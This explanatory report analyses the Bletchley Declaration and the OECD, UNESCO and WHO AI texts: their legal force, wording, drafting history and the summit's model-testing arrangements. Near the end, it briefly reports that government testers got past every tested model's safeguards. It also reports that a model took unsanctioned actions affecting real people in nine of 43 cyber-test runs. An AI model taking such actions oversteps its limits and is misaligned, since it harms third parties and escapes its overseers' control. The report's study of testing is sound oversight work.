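# The Bletchley Declaration and the OECD, UNESCO and WHO frameworks on AI: what they commit states to and how far they can be enforced

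## The texts, the bodies behind them and what "enforceable" means

The Bletchley Declaration is a joint statement on the risks of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed it in November 2023, at a summit the British government hosted at Bletchley Park. Many other texts on AI already existed. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) cites a UN advisory body that in 2024 found hundreds of guides, frameworks and sets of principles on AI from governments, companies and international organisations.

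Six of the related texts come from three intergovernmental organisations: the OECD, UNESCO and the World Health Organization (WHO). Governments adopted two of them as formal instruments: the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) and UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (adopted in 2021, published in 2022). The other four give expert advice on AI in education and health.

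| Date | Text | Issuer | Kind | Governments that accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2019; revisions on 8 November 2023 and 3 May 2024 | Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence | OECD | Recommendation | 46 countries and the EU (May 2024) |
| June 2021 | Ethics and governance of AI for health | WHO | Guidance | No vote |
| 23 November 2021 | Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence | UNESCO | Recommendation | 193 member states |
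| September 2023 | Guidance on generative AI in education and research | UNESCO | Guidance | No vote |
| October 2023 | Regulatory considerations on AI for health | WHO | Guidance | No vote |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Governments at the AI Safety Summit | Declaration | 28 countries and the EU |
| January 2024 | Guidance on large multi-modal models (generative models that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images) in health | WHO | Guidance | No vote |

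### Who belongs to the OECD, UNESCO and the WHO

The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) is a forum in which 38 mostly rich countries compare and coordinate their economic and social policies. Its members range from the United States, Germany and Japan to Colombia, Costa Rica and Türkiye. China and India are not members. Non-members can also accept the AI Recommendation. Governments that have formally accepted it are called "adherents", and the OECD (2024) counted 47 of them in May 2024. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) reports eight non-member adherents, which with the EU and all 38 members make up the 47.

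UNESCO is the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, based in Paris. Almost every country belongs to it, because UN members have a right to join. A state outside the UN needs a two-thirds vote of the General Conference, the assembly of members, under UNESCO's *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022). UNESCO had 193 members when the conference adopted the AI Recommendation, according to AlgorithmWatch's *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021), and 194 by July 2025, according to the BBC's *Trump administration pulls US out of Unesco again*. The number is due to fall at the end of December 2026, when the withdrawal that the United States announced in July 2025 takes effect, according to UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025).

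The WHO, founded in 1948, is the UN agency for health. Its highest body is the World Health Assembly, in which each member state has a seat. The WHO's membership count is disputed. The US government declared its withdrawal complete on 22 January 2026, and *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2017), a guide by the American health policy group KFF, updated in March 2026, counts 193 members without the United States. But when the United States joined, it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice and after paying what it owed, and it has not paid its contributions for 2024 and 2025. The WHO therefore does not treat the American exit as legally binding, according to *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina's Withdrawal From WHO* (Sassmannshausen, 2026). In May 2026 the Assembly declined to recognise Argentina's exit, for which the WHO's constitution has no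 procedure.

WHO membership matters little for using its AI guidance, since any health ministry can read and apply it. Leaving UNESCO matters more, because members must take certain procedural steps once it has adopted a Recommendation. The Bletchley Declaration has no organisation behind it, so it has no members, only the governments that agreed to it.

### Four kinds of text

A **treaty** is an agreement that binds states in international law. Governments normally sign it, ratify it at home and register it with the UN. They must then carry it out in good faith, even if their domestic law conflicts with it. None of the texts in the table is a treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened an AI treaty, the Framework Convention on AI, for signature in September 2024. According to Golpayegani and colleagues, no signatory had ratified it by March 2026,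 so it did not yet bind anyone. The EU's AI Act is binding, but it is EU legislation, not a treaty, and it applies to companies directly.

A **declaration** is a joint political statement by governments. It is not ratified and does not need the backing of an international organisation. The OECD calls similar texts "substantive outcome documents". The governments named in them adopt them at a ministerial or similar meeting, and they usually set out general principles or long-term goals. Calling a text a declaration does not settle whether it is legally binding. In *The Concept of Legalization*, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) point out that this depends on the parties' intent, and that significant agreements between states count as binding unless the parties indicate otherwise. Governments that want to avoid a legal duty therefore tend to take some care over form and wording.

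A **Recommendation**, with a capital R, is a formal instrument that the member states of an organisation adopt under its rules. An OECD Decision binds every member that did not abstain. A Recommendation is not binding, but the OECD describes it as a political commitment and expects adherents to do their best to carry it out. Under UNESCO's constitution, a Recommendation needs only a simple majority in the General Conference, while a convention, which is a treaty, needs two-thirds. Every member must submit either kind of text within a year to its "competent authorities", the domestic bodies with power to act on it. A Recommendation can therefore oblige states to follow a procedure while leaving them free to ignore its content. *UNESCO instruments*, a guide by the advocacy group Right to Education, treats states as politically and morally, though not legally, obliged to implement UNESCO's Recommendations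 on education.

**Guidance** is advice that an organisation publishes, written by its staff and outside experts. Member states have not voted on it or promised to follow it, though a government may follow it closely.

Readers often confuse Recommendations with guidance, partly because the two words mean nearly the same in ordinary English. One organisation may also publish both on the same subject, as UNESCO has done, so an official who mentions "UNESCO's recommendations on AI" could mean either. A Recommendation also tends to lead to guidance. The OECD Council, for example, instructed one of its committees to continue developing practical advice on implementing the AI Recommendation. In the official copy of that Recommendation, the text that governments adopted begins on page seven, after several pages of background material that a reader may mistake for part of the commitment. A notice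 at the front warns that opinions in any added material do not necessarily reflect the members' official views.

Specialists also make mistakes about these texts. Golpayegani and colleagues write that 193 countries have "signed" the UNESCO Recommendation. States sign treaties, but the General Conference adopts a Recommendation by vote, and even a member that voted against it would have to submit it to its authorities. Abbott and colleagues place "recommendations and guidelines" at the same level on their scale of legal obligation, which is reasonable because neither normally creates a duty to obey. The two differ in whether governments consented to them. A critic can remind a government that it accepted a Recommendation, but can't make that argument about a staff paper.

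Declarations and Recommendations are **soft law**, meaning written international norms that states accept politically but that create no legal duty to comply with their content. Guidance fits the term less well because no state has accepted it, but writers often include it. Abbott and colleagues use "soft" more broadly, applying it also to binding treaties that are vague or have no one to apply them. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, observe that governments, firms and activists often prefer soft law, so it need not be a failed attempt at a treaty. It is common where governments disagree about the norms themselves and want to protect their freedom of action, and both conditions plausibly apply to AI.

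### What makes a text enforceable

Hardly any international text, treaties included, is enforceable in the everyday sense that a court can order someone to obey it and the police can compel them to comply. Abbott and colleagues therefore set that test aside and proposed to measure how far states have turned a commitment into law, which they call legalization. It has three dimensions. *Obligation* means that a rule legally binds states or others, so that their conduct is open to scrutiny under the rules and procedures of international law. *Precision* means that the rule defines unambiguously what it requires, allows or forbids. *Delegation* means that states have given third parties authority to implement, interpret and apply the rule, to settle disputes about it and possibly to make further rules. Each dimension is a matter of degree and can be high while the others are low. In ranking the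 combinations, Abbott and colleagues gave most weight to obligation and least to precision.

Enforceability, a more practical notion, is how far someone can hold a government or company to a text it ignores. Five questions based on the three dimensions help to assess it.

1. Does the text create a legal duty?
2. Is it precise enough to be broken?
3. Who checks?
4. Who can complain, and where?
5. What follows a breach?

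Whether a text creates a legal duty is partly a matter of degree. Unconditional obligations are the strongest, followed by duties with escape clauses, and then by treaty language so mild that it hardly constrains anyone, such as a promise to "endeavor" to adopt a policy. Recommendations and guidelines are weaker still, and the weakest texts are those whose makers expressly deny any intent to be bound. A parliament can write the content of a non-binding text into a statute, but the duty then comes from the statute and applies to whomever the statute covers.

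A binding text may still be almost impossible to violate if its terms are vague. In the labour agreement attached to the North American Free Trade Agreement, governments agreed to "provide for high labor standards", and it is hard to say what conduct would plainly fall short of that. Vagueness matters less inside a country, where judges can turn a standard like "do not drive recklessly" into settled rules, case by case. Between states there is often no such judge, so the government whose conduct is in question interprets the rule itself. But a vague rule can be stricter than a precise one. Drivers who normally do 50 miles an hour may slow down more for a sign reading "drive slowly" than for a 55 limit.

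Delegation includes both checking whether states comply and hearing complaints, but an organisation may collect reports from every government and have no power to hear grievances. Checking can mean central enforcement, monitoring with published results, confidential monitoring, or only a meeting at which governments talk. Publishing the results puts some pressure on governments, because most want to look trustworthy. Arrangements for complaints range from political bargaining, the weakest, to a court that private persons can approach directly, the strongest. Under the general law of treaties, only a state injured by the breach may complain, and only after any remedies in the other country's legal system have been exhausted. Unless a treaty gives private persons a way to complain, someone with a grievance against a company must usually rely on domestic law.

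A state that breaks a binding rule and causes injury must make reparation by restoring what it damaged or, failing that, by paying compensation or apologising. If it refuses, the injured state may retaliate within limits, for instance by withdrawing trade concessions or suspending aid. These remedies are not available against a state that disregards soft law, because it has committed no legal breach. Other governments can still protest, cite what the state accepted and apply political pressure, and an organisation may be able to withhold technical help or exclude the state from its discussions.

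These questions concern the arrangements around a text, which are separate from whether governments do what it recommends. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of their definition of legalization so that researchers could investigate whether legalization improves it. Governments also follow rules for reasons other than legalization, including reputation and the hope that others will do the same. Over time, a non-binding declaration can also shape what states do and expect of one another, and so lead to a treaty or to customary law (unwritten rules that bind because states follow them as law).

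The agreements on the ozone layer became more precise over time and later gained ways to check compliance. The Vienna Convention of 1985 placed binding duties on governments, but most were so general that a violation would have been hard to prove, and it gave no independent body authority over them. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol set precise and elaborate binding rules but still gave little authority for anyone to apply them. The parties then developed a system for reviewing implementation and a procedure for cases of non-compliance. That procedure did not let a third party settle disputes, but Abbott and colleagues judged in 2000 that it seemed to have had some effect on how governments behaved.

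## What the Bletchley Declaration says, clause by clause

The Bletchley Declaration does not say whether it is legally binding, but its wording indicates that it almost certainly is not. It does not use "shall" or "agree", the usual verbs of a treaty. It has no provision for signature or ratification, and no body has authority to interpret it. The governments' promises depend on softer verbs, such as "affirm", "welcome" and "resolve", and on the qualifiers attached to them.

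### The run-up to the summit

In 2018 a House of Lords committee suggested that Britain host a global summit on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), the idea was revived in May 2023. That month leading AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI also met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. Sunak announced one in June.

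On 4 September the UK government published five objectives for it:

1. a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI (roughly, the most capable general-purpose models) and of the need to act
2. a process for international collaboration on frontier AI safety
3. safety measures for individual organisations to take
4. areas for joint research, including tests of what models can do and new standards
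5. a demonstration of how safe development would let AI do good around the world

All five are reflected in the Declaration, though it does not use the word "standards". The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a paper on the summit's scope, narrowed the subject further to two kinds of risk: misuse, for example by someone planning a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems that people had meant to keep in line with their values and intentions.

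British officials circulated a draft dated 16 October and aimed to settle the wording by 25 October, as Milligan and Deutsch reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (2023). The governments agreed the final text on 1 November, the first day of the summit.

### General aims and everyday risks

The official text is the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Most of its main verbs express belief. The governments "affirm" or "reaffirm" something six times, and elsewhere they "recognise" and "note". With these verbs, governments accept a principle or a description of the world without saying what they will do. When they "welcome" or "encourage" something, they are mostly commenting on other people's work. They state their own intentions with "resolve", which appears four times, and with two weaker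 phrases, "will focus on" and "look forward to".

In the opening paragraphs, the governments state beliefs and offer encouragement. They affirm that AI should be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible, but the text does not define these terms. They hope to see AI used in health, education, food security, science, clean energy and other fields. They also observe that AI is already used in housing, employment, transport and justice, and that it poses significant risks there too.

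The Bletchley Declaration then lists many matters that need attention, including human rights, fairness, accountability, bias and privacy. The governments call all of these "critically important" and affirm that dealing with them is urgent. They announce no work of their own here, but welcome what others are doing in "existing fora and other relevant initiatives", a phrase that covers the OECD and UNESCO without naming them.

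### What counts as frontier AI

The fourth paragraph defines the "frontier" as highly capable general-purpose models that could perform many kinds of task and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The definition also covers "relevant specific narrow AI", meaning systems built for one task or a few, if it could cause harm.

The term had become common in policy debate earlier that year. According to Ritchie and colleagues, supporters argued that the most capable models needed ever more computing power, so governments could regulate a handful of the riskiest ones and leave most AI companies alone. Critics replied that this would centralise power and direct attention to speculative dangers. Even *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper arguing for this approach, warns that any binding regulation would need "a much more precise definition" of the term.

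The first difficulty is the word "today's". If it means November 2023, the standard is GPT-4, the OpenAI model that participants at the summit treated as typical of the latest systems. Any model that matches GPT-4 then permanently counts as frontier AI, and by 2026 that includes a great many models. If "today" means the date on which the Declaration is read, a model can stop being frontier AI without changing, because a competitor has released a better one. The second reading fits the rest of the text better, since the governments plan to keep up their understanding "as capabilities continue to increase".

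The EU's AI Act uses almost the same phrase in its definition of "high-impact capabilities", and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) likewise treats it as referring to a set of models that changes over time. But the Act also sets a numerical threshold for the computation used in training, so a company can work out in advance whether it is likely to fall under the rules. The Declaration has no such threshold, and nobody is responsible for deciding which models qualify.

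A moving threshold can still be checkable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) describes one in which a regulator looks at the largest existing model every three months, and any new model trained with at least a tenth as much computation faces extra reporting duties. If the largest model had taken 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold for the next quarter would be 10²⁵. Training computation is an imperfect measure of ability, though, and has become a worse one. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), later stages of training and the computing power a model uses while answering now matter more than they did.

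A narrow biology model is a harder case. In a 2025 paper cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers used genome language models, which work with DNA sequences, to design new bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Such a model is not general-purpose, so it can only qualify as "relevant specific narrow AI". The sentence is ambiguous about whether narrow systems must also match today's most advanced models. If they must, it is unclear which capabilities to compare, because a genome model may be far better than any chatbot at designing a virus but unable to write a letter.

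If a narrow system need only be capable of causing harm to fall under the declaration, someone has to decide which systems meet that test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that nobody can judge this by looking at the model alone, because how much a model helps an attacker also depends on the attacker's skill, access to a laboratory, and whether the companies that make DNA to order screen what they sell.

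The Declaration does not mention open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research group, calculates that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. On a strict reading, the Declaration excludes a model in that position because it does not match the most advanced. Yet a closed model with the same abilities was at the frontier four months earlier, and its developer could still have withdrawn it. Nobody can withdraw an open model once it is released, as one of the summit's roundtables observed, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a collection of summaries agreed with the roundtable chairs.

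Later definitions deal with this better. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts as frontier any general-purpose model or system no more than a year behind the best. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A model four months behind the best would normally meet both definitions.

The Declaration's wording has nevertheless lasted. Companies agreed to a nearly identical definition at the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, although *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) still found no agreed definition in November 2026. The loose wording does little harm in the Declaration, because no duty depends on whether a given model meets the definition, but it would do a lot of harm in a statute.

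### The risks the governments named

The governments name two sources of danger, "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The second phrase is diplomatic language for AI that does things its makers did not want and that people may struggle to stop. They add that such problems are hard to predict, partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do. They are especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and mention that frontier AI may amplify disinformation.

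The next clause contains the Declaration's best-known words, that there is potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The Declaration does not define "catastrophic", give a probability or say when such harm might occur. It also does not use the words "extinction" or "existential", even though the statement of May 2023 had put extinction at the centre of the debate.

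The participants probably could not have agreed on stronger wording. The roundtable on misuse concluded that GPT-4 and its equivalents made attacks "slightly easier" for less sophisticated people. The roundtable on loss of control found that current models posed no existential risk, but that there was too little evidence to rule one out for future systems. Governments could accept the sentence whether they thought catastrophe likely or remote. It still has political value, because a government that later dismissed catastrophic risk from AI altogether would be contradicting a text it had agreed to.

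### What the governments expect of developers

The Declaration says that companies developing frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, and that they should meet it through safety testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". It contains no promise by any company.

*Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) describes this as a call for developers to accept "primary responsibility", which is stronger than the Declaration's wording. Primary responsibility puts developers ahead of everyone else, while a "particularly strong responsibility" allows governments to have an equally strong one. The Declaration also does not specify to whom developers are responsible or what happens if they skip the tests.

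The governments also encourage "all relevant actors" to provide "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" about their plans to measure, monitor and reduce potentially harmful capabilities. A company could satisfy this by publishing a plan without ever reporting whether it followed it. It could also publish only part of its plan and argue that the context made the rest inappropriate to share.

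### What the governments intend to do

The Declaration uses some form of "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times, and "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks" twice. One of these phrases qualifies the commitment on frontier risks, where the governments resolve to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". Each government can therefore judge for itself whether action is appropriate, and no one else has authority to overrule that judgment. Without the qualifier, a government that understood a risk and did nothing would have gone back on its word.

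The mention of national circumstances has a fairer purpose. Rwanda and the United States both agreed to the text, and it would make little sense for them to adopt the same rules for companies that only one of them has. But a government that could regulate such companies and prefers not to can rely on the phrase as easily as one that has none.

The Declaration also combines several qualifiers in a single clause. In the paragraph on who should take part, the governments reaffirm that collaboration "should endeavour to engage and involve a broad range of partners as appropriate". To establish a breach, a critic would have to show that nobody had tried to include a group whose inclusion was appropriate.

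The agenda for frontier AI has two parts. Governments are to identify risks of shared concern and build a scientific understanding of them. They are also to build "respective risk-based policies", meaning that each country writes its own, alongside more transparency from developers, "appropriate evaluation metrics", tools for safety testing, and more expertise within government. The governments resolve to support an international research network, keep up a global dialogue and continue research on frontier AI safety. They look forward to meeting again in 2024.

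Applied to each of these intentions, the question of what act would break it gives the following results.

| Intention | What would break it | How hard a breach would be to show |
|---|---|---|
| Work together on the broad range of AI risks | Refusing all cooperation on AI | Very hard: taking part in any one forum is enough |
| Intensify, sustain and broaden cooperation on frontier risks | Cutting back contacts, or adding no countries | Hard: the text sets no starting level to measure from |
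| Build a shared scientific understanding of the risks | Blocking or boycotting all joint research | Hard: a government can do very little without blocking anything |
| Build risk-based national policies | Having no policy at all on frontier AI | Hard: there is no deadline, and countries may differ |
| Support an international research network | Openly opposing one | Hard: the text requires no money, staff or data |
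| Sustain a global dialogue and continue safety research | Leaving every forum, or ending all such research | Very hard: almost any meeting or project counts |
| Meet again in 2024 | Reaching the end of 2024 without a meeting | Easy, but the governments only "look forward" to it |

The only item with a date has the weakest verb. It was also the easiest to keep, and the governments kept it by meeting in Seoul in May 2024. The other items resemble the promise in the North American labour agreement to "provide for high labor standards". A government would breach them if it completely reversed course, but it could fall far short without anyone being able to prove it.

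One advantage of this kind of drafting is that it let 28 countries agree within weeks on a subject most of them had only begun to study. Meyer's verdict on the day of publication, in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it's a solid start* (2023), still seems about right for the text, though not for everything that followed from it.

### Who agreed, and what China's presence meant

The UK government's published text ends with a list of "the countries represented": Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kenya, the Netherlands, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. The list also includes the European Union, but not Russia. A note explains that "countries" includes international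 organisations acting within their powers.

These governments were "represented", meaning that each had a delegation there when the governments agreed the text. Journalists and scholars often write that they "signed" the Declaration, which is less accurate.

New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, nearly a year later. The Declaration has no procedure for joining, so the British government added a line to the web page. In the New Zealand government's *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*, the minister Judith Collins called the Declaration "an important international agreement" and said that people "must" design and use AI responsibly, although the Declaration itself says "should".

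China was the most contested name on the list. Some Conservative politicians opposed inviting it, and Sunak's predecessor, Liz Truss, criticised him for the invitation. Ritchie and colleagues report that his team thought an agreement without China would mean far less, and that nobody was sure China would come. Sunak argued publicly that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers.

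The case for inviting China is strong. In *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023), Jeffrey Ding, a specialist on Chinese technology, said that China and the United States were the two major players in developing some of these models. A statement on frontier risk that left out either country would have looked like one bloc's position. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) called the decision politically challenging but correct, though it accepted that some Chinese interests in AI diverged substantially from those of democracies.

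The divergence was visible at the summit, where Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, said that countries have "equal rights to develop and use AI" whatever their size, Reuters reported. The United States had tightened its limits on selling advanced chips to China two weeks earlier, and Bill Drexel, an analyst at an American think tank, took the remark as a reference to those limits. Wu also defended the open release of models. His delegation wanted developing countries to have a larger say in AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*.

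It is harder to establish what China's agreement cost in precision. The October draft gives some idea of what the governments changed.

| Draft of 16 October | Final text |
|---|---|
| AI "must be" safe, trustworthy and responsible | AI "should be" |
| "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
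| "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |
| AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence" | "unintended issues of control" |

Most of the changes made the text softer or vaguer. The last one matters most, because the draft described a specific way people might lose control and the final text does not. But Milligan and Deutsch, who saw the draft, do not report who asked for any particular wording, and China was not the only government with reasons to want leeway. The European Commission, for example, wanted the text to fit the EU's AI legislation. Some of the vaguest language, including "context-appropriate", was already in the October documents.

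On 2 November ten of the countries and the EU, without China, agreed a more specific statement with leading companies on testing models, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). This is the one piece of indirect evidence that including China made the Declaration less precise. India, Brazil and all three African countries were also absent, though, so the contrast may only show that smaller groups of similar governments can agree on more. China probably did make the Declaration somewhat less precise, as any government with different interests would have, but nobody has shown by how much.

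Whether the trade was worth it depends partly on what came next. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke et al., 2025) lists joint support for UN resolutions on AI, a round of talks between the two governments, and an agreement to limit the use of AI in controlling nuclear weapons. These steps came after the Declaration, but that is only weak evidence that it caused them. Drexel thought at the time that anyone who saw the two countries coming together was missing the larger rivalry. Robert Trager of Oxford University disagreed, pointing out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons while on bad terms.

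### The dispute over present harms

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Amnesty International and the trade union federations of Britain and the United States, told Sunak in an open letter that the summit was "a missed opportunity". The signatories objected to a "closed door event" preoccupied with remote dangers, while people were already losing jobs because of algorithmic decisions or being unfairly profiled when they applied for loans. They also objected that the companies building frontier systems were helping to shape the rules for those systems. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) gives the letter's main passages.

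Some of the few campaigners admitted made a similar case on the first day. In CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), they called for governments to enforce existing laws and pass new ones, with independent testing and ways for injured people to seek redress. They cited a decade of evidence on discrimination, privacy and security failures, and warned that a society unable to handle these problems would be unprepared for later ones. That last argument is the hardest to dismiss, because it holds even for someone who cares only about catastrophe. Testing regimes, liability rules and competent regulators help against both present harms and catastrophic ones.

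The criticism that the Declaration ignores present harms is only partly right. The governments acknowledged risks in housing, employment and justice, called them urgent, and resolved to cooperate on "the broad range of risks posed by AI". But the two-part agenda and the research network are both about frontier AI, and the Declaration contains no equivalent plans for everyday harms.

British officials defended the summit by saying that other bodies were already handling bias, misinformation and job losses, and that it should not duplicate their work. That division of labour is reasonable if those bodies can act. But the campaigners wanted enforceable law, and of the forums the officials named, the Council of Europe was still negotiating its AI treaty and the OECD's Recommendation on AI was not binding.

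The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), published when the meeting ended, went further than the Declaration. It records that participants wanted current harms tackled with "the same energy, cross-disciplinary expertise, and urgency" as frontier risks, and that they disagreed about which risks should come first. A roundtable on society described known frontier AI as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Its chair, Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, also signed the campaigners' statement. So the critics had some influence on the discussion. But the Chair's Summary is Britain's account of the meeting, and the other governments did not adopt it as a joint text. In a joint statement published afterwards by the Royal Academy of Engineering, Britain's national academies also urged action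 on both immediate and longer-term risks.

None of this resolves the complaint about who took part. The British government had planned for about 100 participants and had around 150. Before the summit it met civil society groups and held public events with the academies and others. Yet when leaders met company executives on the second day, civil society had three representatives in the meeting, according to Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing*. One of them, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, warned that power was becoming concentrated in a few companies (*Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, 2023).

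A larger delegation might not have changed the Declaration. Officials had aimed to finish the wording a week before the summit opened, so campaigners who arrived on 1 November came too late to influence it.

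## What else the summit agreed, and what came of it

The summit produced several results besides the Declaration, and these had different backers. All the countries present agreed to support a scientific report on frontier AI. Ten of them and the EU agreed a statement on safety testing with a group of companies. Britain acted alone in launching the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and researches their risks, and in writing the Chair's Summary. The 28 countries therefore did not agree to test AI models before release, and it is doubtful whether even the ten and the EU did.

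### Who promised what on testing

The testing statement, which the UK government published on 2 November 2023, names eleven governments: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. It also names ten companies, none of them Chinese: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Google owns Google DeepMind, so the list covers nine separate firms.

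The wording is as cautious as the Declaration's. Governments "recognise their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", which stops short of a promise. The role also covers only models "developed within their countries", under each country's own law. Eight of the ten companies were American, Mistral is French, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. On a strict reading, Britain had a recognised role in evaluating the models of only one of the ten companies. Another sentence preserves the responsibilities of governments wherever people use the models, but gives those governments no right to see the models.

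The rest of the governments' part consists of plans. They "plan, depending on their circumstances" to invest in public testing capacity, and "will plan to" share results with countries where a model will be in use, if they can do so safely and appropriately. They also plan to exchange staff, work towards common testing methods and develop shared standards "in due course".

The companies accept that developers have a responsibility to design and run safety tests and to find technical ways of reducing risks. They do not promise to give any government a model or to hold back a release if the tests go badly.

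In the Chair's Summary, the UK government described something firmer.

| Point | Testing statement | Chair's Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | All participants acknowledge that someone must rigorously assess new models before and after deployment | Countries and companies "agreed to state-led testing of the next generation of models" before release |
| What governments do | They "recognise their increasing role" and plan to invest | They "committed, depending on their circumstances", to develop state-led evaluation |
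| What companies do | They accept responsibility for devising and conducting tests | They agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models |
| Access for the British institute | No promise | Britain "welcomed commitments" from companies to allow testing before deployment |

The joint statement is better evidence of what the participants accepted than Britain's account, because they all put their names to it. The companies may have made firmer promises at the summit, and Britain's account is believable because some of them let the institute examine models within a year. But only Britain recorded any such promises, so they are a poor basis for holding the companies to account.

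The UK government went further still in its press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, in which Sunak called the outcome "a historic agreement" and said companies should not "mark their own homework". Germany and Australia were more reserved in the same document. The German government was "interestedly taking notice" of the new British institute. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called voluntary commitments good but said they "will not be meaningful without more accountability". Singapore, by contrast, agreed to work directly with the institute on tools for evaluating models. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both praised the institute but did not mention giving it a model to test.

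### Testing in practice

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that Parliament would have to legislate to give it one. According to a UK government factsheet, the institute tests leading systems before and after deployment, and companies use the findings to strengthen their safeguards. Developers therefore decide whether the institute sees a model early and what to do about the results.

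For more than two years this worked better than the 2023 wording suggested it would. The statement's first milestone for the British institute was to have its tests ready for the models due in 2024. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, says that by October 2024 it had carried out several pre-release tests, had published results for four language models and had a cooperation agreement with its American counterpart. In November 2024 it announced that the two had jointly evaluated an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

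The American institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tests models from major technology firms before release. A briefing by the Royal Australian Air Force says these tests cover cybersecurity and national security risks, which is a narrower scope than the "national security, safety and societal risks" in the 2023 statement.

By December 2025 the British institute had tested more than 30 frontier models, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). Its testers got past the safeguards of every one, although this took about 40 times as long as it once had. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best models in 2023 could manage cyber tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience, and that in 2025 they began to complete tasks that usually need ten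 years or more. They also finished hour-long software tasks over 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023.

The models of 2026 exceeded those figures. In April two British ministers, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), warned business leaders in the letter *AI cyber threats* that new models could do hacking work that once required rare expertise. They relied partly on the AI Security Institute's test of Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had withheld from general release. According to the letter, as quoted by the law firm Wiggin, the institute found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model. Soon afterwards OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish. The institute has found that the length of cyber tasks models can complete alone doubles every few months, and that the doubling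 has become faster.

The ministers' letter is good evidence that the testing has some practical use. Without the institute, the government would have had to rely on Anthropic's account of what Mythos could do, or wait for someone to attack a British company with something like it.

Testing has also created risks. In August 2026 the institute reported that Mythos 5, a later model, had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a cyber test (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). The testers had left internet access on, which they no longer do by default, and the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards.

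### The interruption of September 2026

Access became less reliable in 2026, apparently more because of the American government than the companies. In June the government imposed export restrictions on Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5, after the Commerce Department raised concerns that users could get around the models' safeguards. The restrictions temporarily blocked foreign users from both models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

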